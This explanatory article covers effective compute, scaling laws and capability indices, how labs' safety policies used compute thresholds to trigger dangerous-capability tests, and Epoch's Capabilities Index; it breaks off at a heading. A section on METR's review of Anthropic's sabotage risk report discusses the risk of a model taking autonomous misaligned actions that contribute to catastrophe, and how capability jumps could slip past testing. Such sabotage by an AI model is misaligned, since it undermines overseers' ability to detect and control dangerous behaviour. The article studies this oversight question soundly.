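# Effective-compute indices: do AI developers' internal capability metrics track public trend lines?

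## What effective compute and capability indices measure

AI developers keep internal measures of how much each new model improves on earlier ones. Some track effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Others track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before fine-tuning, or a capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For years developers kept most of these figures private, and outsiders followed progress through public trend lines, chiefly those of the research institute Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published parts of their internal records, which let outsiders begin to compare the private measures with the public ones.

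The measures are hard to compare because they respond to different changes. A company can greatly improve a model after pretraining without changing its pretraining loss. It can also double its effective compute without buying more chips.

### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6×10^24 FLOP. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude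 models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over text the developer kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms, corresponds to the uncertainty of a coin toss between two tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

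Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. Its simplest form is:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because the text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ho and colleagues start from a longer version with separate terms for parameters and data, but these merge into a single compute term when the developer divides its compute optimally between the two.

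The exponent α is small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated E at 1.9 for their text and α at 0.093. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the removable loss, and halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study that they cite used different data and a different tokenizer and found an exponent of 0.154, which would reduce the compute needed for halving to 90 times. The constants therefore apply only to a particular dataset and setup. E is especially hard to estimate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 post that made OpenAI's loss record public, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that the floor for the company's own test text is unknown.

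### Compute multipliers and effective compute

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method reduces the operations needed to reach the same result. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can get a coding score for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay on the subject, quotes the passage.

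Effective compute is the training compute times the multiplier. Suppose a developer uses 5×10^25 FLOP for a training run, with a new method that needs a third as much compute as the old one to produce an equally good model. The multiplier is 3, so the run counts as 1.5×10^26 effective FLOP. This figure is an estimate of the compute the old method would have needed. For a frontier model, it usually relies on extrapolation, since few developers would pay to train such a large model the old way just to check. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* calls the compute actually used "physical FLOP" to distinguish it from effective compute.

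With a multiplier m, the scaling law becomes L = E + A·(m·C)^(−α). At α = 0.093, a multiplier of 3 lowers the removable loss, L − E, by only about 10%. A small difference in loss therefore corresponds to a large difference in effective compute, and errors in E and α carry over into any estimate of effective compute made from a measured loss.

Multipliers are easy to miscount. Multiplying together the gains from separate improvements can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models, the individual gains implied a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes another error, double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the bigger cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed where the old one ran at 60%. Engineers then restore the 60%. If the company records that repair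 as a multiplier of 1.5 and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same gain twice. The essay says its author has no experience training language models, but the accounting point does not depend on such experience. Counting the operations actually performed, as the definition of training compute requires, avoids the double counting.

### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the measure goes back to OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured how few training operations newer designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. The figure was somewhat sensitive to how much of AlexNet's training was counted.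 AlexNet got nearly all of its accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those passes would have reduced the gain to a factor of 30.

Hernandez and Brown then combined this trend with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, that compute grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They defined effective compute as the compute that would have been needed to bring 2012 models to 2018 abilities by scaling up compute, parameters and data, with some tuning but no new methods. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, and they thought the efficiency figure was probably too low because their method doesn't count the advances that first make a capability possible.

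Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, applied the method to language models. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard text collections, then fitted a scaling law in which "effective" parameters and data grow exponentially with the calendar year. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. They left out everything that happens after pretraining.

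Their figure became the usual citation, but one of the paper's authors has since cast doubt on it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The author points out that the model assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given moment, which is plainly false. The author also relays a critique by Parker Whitfill that implies the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Published estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess, including post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

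Part of this spread arises because studies measure "equally good" differently. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used capability scores of finished models to estimate how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved level fell. The result was 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. Later developers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs, so catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer's private effective-compute series also depends on how that developer measures capability, so comparing it with a public series makes little sense without knowing which measure each developer chose. The same problem affects safety policies that use growth in effective compute to trigger new tests.

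### Gains that depend on scale

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations responsible but could not find them in small-scale experiments. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

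They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes, and found that the gap widened with scale. To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the estimated gain from switching to Transformers was 352-fold. Across all the innovations they reviewed, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data, and the value of both changes depends on size.

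The scaling law makes the mechanism plain. Let the old method follow E + A·C^(−α) and the new one E + B·C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the old method would need gives a multiplier of

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier doesn't depend on C. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. With β a quarter larger than α, every tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8. A developer who measures a multiplier of 3 in small test runs may therefore have a much larger one at full scale. Strictly, the example above should be written as "a multiplier of 3 at 5×10^25 FLOP".

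The choice of reference method matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The multiplier of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same series stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the second figure, citing studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute and reaches 7 or even 20. If those studies are right, the multiplier would grow against an ordinary Transformer too, though the rate would still depend on the reference.

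It is unclear how far to trust the extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the single-multiplier model as conclusively refuted and describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to exploit them. It also raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Epoch AI is more cautious. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the headline figures depend on extending a line across about five orders of magnitude. Those figures also leave out most of the gains from better data. Capabilities have kept improving while training compute has grown little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. These objections do not overturn the narrower finding that a multiplier measured at one size need not hold at another.

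### Inputs, loss and finished models

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model's training, while pretraining loss measures the performance of the base model, the network at the end of pretraining. Capability indices and METR's time horizon measure the performance of the finished model. The time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that adds its own benchmarks.

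Developers turn a base model into a finished product through post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which stresses that loss does not depend on post-training at all. The developer measures loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins.

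For a similar reason, a loss test does not capture the gains from extra computation at answer time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, to try an approach, find an error and start again. A loss test scores each next-token prediction directly, so the model cannot do this working first. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not change its perplexity.

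Kaplan's post set loss beside AECI scores for several models, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four of OpenAI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises 22 points while the loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four but ranks third on the index. The pattern is milder in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

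Loss and measured capability diverged for a while at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the company's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concluded that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The relation between loss and capability can also change as loss nears its floor, where OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in capability.

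An index can also miss changes in capability, because it depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers turned to reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning, but one of its four metrics showed no such change. That metric was based on machine-learning tasks that give models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

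Outsiders can run benchmarks on any model they can use, but they cannot measure the loss of an unreleased base model, and for many models they can only guess at the training compute. The public trend lines of Epoch AI and METR therefore follow finished models, and a developer's loss curve or effective-compute series has no direct public counterpart.

### Level jumps and slope changes

When a new model lands above a trend line, it may reflect a level jump, which is a one-time gain followed by growth at the old rate, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate itself. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising 10 points a year. With a level jump, it might gain 10 points at once and then continue rising 10 points a year. With a slope change, it might start rising 20 points a year without an initial jump.

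| Time since the change | Old trend | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 months | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| 12 months | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 24 months | 120 | 130 | 140 |

After a year both stand at 120. An analyst who compares that figure with the 100 from just before the change gets growth of 20 points a year in both cases. The slope ratio (the growth rate after the date divided by the rate before it) is therefore 2 in both, although only the one with the slope change has doubled its pace. After two years the same calculation still gives 2 for the slope change but 1.5 for the jump, and the ratio for the jump keeps falling towards 1.

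Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it normally grows tenfold a year, a single new multiplier of 10 adds a year's progress at once, and growth then continues at its earlier rate. A lasting change of slope would usually require multipliers to arrive faster or compute to grow faster. But a single scale-dependent method can also steepen the line, so a steeper line doesn't prove that researchers have begun to make discoveries faster. With the exponents used above, where β is a quarter larger than α, one such discovery makes effective compute grow 1.25 times as fast on the logarithmic scale, as long as the developer keeps adding compute at the same pace and the old method remains the reference.

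OpenAI's loss record shows how open the question can be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. If so, the rate should fall again once that research has been applied. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as definitely true.

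## Effective compute as a testing trigger in developers' safety policies

Developers first made public commitments about effective compute in their safety policies, where they used it to decide when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities. Serious tests take a long time, so a company can't run them continuously. A fixed schedule also works poorly, because a model may improve far more in one quarter than in the next. Effective compute gave developers a way to tie the tests to how far the model had advanced.

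The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as the company's models became more dangerous, required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) and the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) had similar triggers, usually given as 6x and 2x respectively. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer would reach a 2x trigger about every three and a half months, a 4x trigger every seven months and a 6x trigger every nine.

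### How the fourfold rule worked

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. If a model was about to reach level 3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training it.

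Anthropic risked noticing dangerous capabilities too late, because a model keeps improving during testing and a meaningful test of a partly trained model may require fine-tuning it first. The company therefore designed its tests to give an early warning, and aimed for a buffer of 6x effective compute between the warning and the level of concern.

If the tests first give a warning at an effective compute of W, a 6x buffer puts the real threshold at 6W. With a test at every 4x increase in effective compute, the worst case is that a model passes a test just below W and isn't tested again until just below 4W. It fails that test, but its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches 6W, which gives the testers some time to finish. If the interval were also 6x, they would have no time left in the worst case.

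Anthropic defined effective compute roughly as the compute that training would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to estimate this by tracking how the model's capabilities grew with scale, for example by measuring loss on a test set. That example doesn't quite fit the definition, which includes fine-tuning improvements, because fine-tuning doesn't affect the base model's loss. A second rule covered part of this gap by requiring tests every three months, regardless of effective compute, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

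### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy, and the results are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, a trivial delay. More importantly, the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time.

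The fourfold testing interval depends on that buffer. If the threshold were actually only 3x above the warning level W, a model could pass one test just below W and be well beyond the threshold by the next test, at almost 4W.

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, kept the 4x figure but removed the buffer. It also split testing into a quick preliminary assessment and a full one. Anthropic would fully assess a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model could meet that standard by gaining at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or by accumulating six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Otherwise, no further testing was required, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

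Anthropic also redefined a K-fold increase in effective compute to mean that a pretrained model had improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. The company planned to measure this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it was worried about. This makes the figure more useful for safety but harder to compare with other developers' figures. The result depends on the weights, because a model trained on much more code might gain 4x on the coding data and far less on ordinary prose. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

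Anthropic set the six-month rule in calendar time because it had no metric for how much fine-tuning, prompting and other methods applied after pretraining had improved a model. Anthropic said it had doubled the interval from three months because the shorter schedule had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, considered the schedule weaker than the original because Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The commentary argued for a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. The criticism is fair as far as the wording goes, since a six-month trigger guarantees little if the company can choose when to check whether it has been reached.

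The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept both triggers and also used effective compute to decide when training had to stop. If Anthropic could not yet provide the level 3 security a model required, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. The policy defined "equal" as 1x the effective compute of the first model, and Anthropic would monitor new models during pretraining and pause any that reached that level. This use required ranking two models correctly, which is harder than detecting that one is roughly four times ahead.

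### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, has no effective-compute trigger for testing. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

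None of these conditions is numerical. Effective compute remains only in a footnote, as "effective scaleup", where it helps explain the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic now uses its own judgement to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

How much outsiders lost is less clear. They could never check the 4x trigger because Anthropic didn't publish its models' effective compute, but anyone can see whether a Risk Report has appeared within six months. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken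 their own policies.

The old scheme could also fail if relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale, and a new schedule does not remove this weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility of such sudden changes among the limitations of its misalignment analysis. If they occur, no fixed multiple of compute is a safe testing interval, because a model may cross the whole buffer between one test and the next.

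### What Anthropic told METR about Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic also used effective compute to argue that a new model was not too different from an old one. That summer it prepared a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in part that a model only a limited step in effective compute beyond its predecessor is unlikely to have dramatic new abilities that the tests missed. For Opus 4, the predecessor was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

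METR reviewed the report and received an estimate of the size of that step, but Anthropic redacted the number from the published report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redaction appropriate because such details could help competitors. METR also found, however, that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the claims were those about differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement to the public version that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute.

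METR also asked how Anthropic had arrived at the estimate. The company at first gave a little information about its method, and later explained how it estimated compute multipliers. It also gave details on whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was consistent with an extrapolation from early in reinforcement learning. This comparison was useful because it might reveal an unexpected jump during reinforcement learning, which an estimate based on pretraining would not show.

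METR could question Anthropic about the estimates but could not directly verify their accuracy. To do so, it would probably have needed the training records, the experiments behind each multiplier and the scaling curve of the older method. METR had reason to want more than assurances, because a developer's first answer about its own training can be wrong even when it is cooperating. When METR asked how much training pressure Anthropic had put on the model's written reasoning, the company first answered that the amount was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

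The conclusion that the risk was low also rested on evidence other than effective compute. METR had measured the time horizons of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 itself, and Anthropic had supplied test results and observations from early use. METR made the minor criticism that Anthropic had not made clear how much weight the continuity argument carried relative to this other evidence. Outside readers therefore know that a private estimate of effective compute supported the case, but not what the estimate was or how much weaker the case would be if the estimate were wrong.

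### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Both the testing trigger and the continuity argument assume that a large gain in capability will appear as a large gain in effective compute. OpenAI's 2025 models show that a developer could easily miss a large gain in capability.

Before GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, each new GPT model had used more training compute than the one before, and each whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed that model on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch gave no FLOP figure for either model and called the exact numbers uncertain.

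The comparison covers only the final training run. If it included experiments, GPT-5's total would probably be higher, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI attributed the result to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Then researchers found the techniques behind reasoning models, which let them use far more compute effectively in post-training. Epoch estimated that these techniques could cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of 10.

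In its illustration, a developer using the older approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could produce an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

From there, post-training was also the cheaper way to improve the smaller model further. Tripling post-training would add $4 million to the model's cost, while tripling the pretraining would add $40 million, and Epoch thought the extra post-training would be at least as useful. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the size of the effect varies by benchmark.

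Applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5 would presumably have made a stronger model still. Epoch thought OpenAI didn't do this mostly for lack of time. Post-training on this scale takes many experiments, which cost more with a larger model, and high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch was unsure how much that mattered.

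### What a threshold would have to count

If OpenAI had followed a 4x rule based on training compute alone and had last run full tests on GPT-4.5, the rule would not have required new tests for GPT-5, which probably used less training compute. A rule based on pretraining loss would probably have failed to trigger new tests too, since OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

To register the gain, the rule would have to convert post-training into an equivalent amount of pretraining. Let f be GPT-5's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4.5's, and let m be the compute multiplier from all the new methods, including post-training. The rule then requires a test when

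m·f ≥ 4

If f were one tenth, as in Epoch's illustration, m would have to reach 40. The tenfold saving that Epoch estimated would only bring the smaller model level with the larger one, at 1x. So even a rule that counted everything might not have required testing for GPT-5, if its lead over GPT-4.5 was worth less than 4x. That would be consistent with the rule's design, which allows gains below 4x. But a developer that left post-training out of m could miss a post-training gain of any size.

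m is hard to estimate because it depends on the task. The developer has to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the finished GPT-5. A model without reasoning training might need an enormous amount of extra pretraining to match it on a problem that takes pages of working, if it could at all. But the larger GPT-4.5 might already be better at recalling facts. GPT-5 could therefore be far above the threshold in one domain and below 1x in another. Anthropic's 2024 definition allowed for differences between tasks, but it applied only to pretrained models. For gains made after pretraining, the policy used elapsed time as the trigger for testing.

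Other items are hard to assign to a single model. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the compute that trained the large model should count towards the small one. Counting it could give two small models with identical training runs very different totals, but leaving it out could let a developer move much of its compute outside the measure.

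The calendar rule was meant to cover gains that effective compute missed, but post-training was growing too fast for it. By one estimate that Epoch cited, developers could scale up this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. That is about 5.6-fold in three months and 32-fold in six, though the 32-fold figure is an upper guess at what one developer might do between tests. If tripling post-training compute improved a model as much as tripling pretraining compute, Anthropic's original three-month interval roughly matched its 4x rule, and the six-month interval allowed far more growth. Anthropic switched to six months in October 2024, at about the time the new techniques arrived and before anyone could have known how quickly they would spread.

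Another number in the 2023 policy became outdated in the same way. When deciding whether a model belonged to level 3, Anthropic counted any capability that someone could add with post-training that cost less than 1% of total training. In Epoch's older example, normal post-training cost $2 million out of a total of $202 million, so 1% of the total would cover almost all of it. In the newer example, post-training makes up about 9% of the total, so 1% would cover only about a ninth of it. Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in the 2024 revision, along with the buffer.

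Post-training could not keep growing at that pace for long. Starting from 1% of the pretraining budget and growing tenfold every four months, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch therefore thought the fast growth would last little more than a year and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. A return to larger pretraining runs would make loss a better guide again, and OpenAI later proposed limits based on loss.

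A developer could avoid the conversion into compute by testing again whenever a finished model's scores rise by a set amount. It would then need a common scale for scores from different benchmarks, because some benchmarks are too easy for new models and others are too hard for old ones.

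## Epoch's Capabilities Index and how its public trend line is drawn

Most AI benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, and some within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a common scale for models and benchmarks that works even if the models took different tests. Google DeepMind funded the work, and some of its safety researchers took part. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method, but Epoch AI runs it as an independent product with public code.

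### From test scores to one number

Epoch starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The table covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Much of it is empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The scores come from Epoch's own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports on their own models. Developers may report only their flattering results, so Epoch relies on its own runs and the leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results, to reduce the bias. It has no similar remedy when developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it concedes that the index may overrate those models.

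The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has one ability, C_m, which is its ECI. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law). The model's expected score on the benchmark is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model with an ability of 150 has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 145 would be expected to score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 about 95%. Going from 160 to 170 adds only four percentage points, which is why a benchmark that models have nearly mastered can't separate strong models from very strong ones.

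A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can tell apart. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore measures models near its difficulty more precisely than WeirdML does, but is less useful for models far from it.

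Epoch links two benchmarks through the models that have taken both. Suppose one model took only an old test, another took only a new one, and several others took both. The shared models' scores show how much harder the new test is, so Epoch can compare the first two models even though they have no test in common. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so Epoch did not build a trend into the scores.

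### Fitting the model

For the index's first year, Epoch fitted a single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes to the observed scores by least squares, with a ridge penalty that discouraged extreme values. It estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. In November 2026 it changed to a Bayesian method, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say gives better-justified ranges. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, adds that the new method allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch could now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

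The Bayesian fit begins with wide, flat assumptions about abilities and difficulties and works out which combinations are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI reports the mean of each model's plausible abilities as its ECI, with a 90% interval around it. The fit also has to allow for noise. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own noise level σ_b. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is

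2σ_b·√(μ(1 − μ))

With a noise level of 0.1, a model's actual score would typically differ from its expected score by 10 percentage points if the expected score is 50%, and by about 4 points if it is 95%.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Without such a rule, the estimated ability of a model with nearly full marks on every test would have no clear upper limit.

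The change of method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than the original GPT-4. Describing a model with a single number is a bigger simplification. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent refit, used four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In the summer of 2026, it put models ahead of every group of humans on scientific knowledge but behind human experts on fluid intelligence. The extra detail made the fit less stable, since four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that moved the projected dates for overtaking humans by months or years. One axis gives a steadier trend line, but a model that is excellent in one field and mediocre elsewhere may get a low ECI.

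### An arbitrary scale

The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. The expected scores would stay the same if Epoch added 1,000 to every ability and difficulty, or if it doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope. The benchmark data therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale or the size of its unit.

Epoch fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The two anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The upper anchor was GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but it is GPT-5 with high effort in Epoch's December 2025 table. If the extra effort makes GPT-5 more capable, this change slightly shrinks every other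 distance on the scale.

Rescaling the index doesn't change the ratio between two slopes. Multiplying every score by k turns growth of 6 and then 14 points a year into 6k and then 14k, so the ratio stays the same. Epoch AI therefore calls absolute slopes meaningless and treats only relative changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress.

A nonlinear change of scale can change the slope ratio. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If an index rises steadily from 130 to 140 in one year and to 150 in the next, its slope ratio is 1. By that conversion, a time horizon that began at one hour would reach 4 hours after the first year and 16 after the second. The gains would be 3 hours and then 12, for a slope ratio of 4. Both scales rank the models in the same order and describe the same progress, but only the time horizon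 shows an acceleration.

The ECI's curvature comes from the logistic formula. On a given benchmark, each additional point of ability multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by 100% minus that score) by the same factor, e^α. This is a sensible way to define equal steps, but not the only one, and another S-shaped curve would bend the scale slightly.

The way ECI links benchmarks on a single scale can also bend the trend line. If the fit underestimates how steeply scores on the newest, hardest benchmarks rise with capability, it converts a given rise in those scores into too many ECI points. This stretches the top of the scale relative to the bottom, so steady progress appears to speed up. A claim of acceleration is therefore safer when the acceleration also appears in a measure that doesn't link benchmarks this way.

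### The trend since 2024

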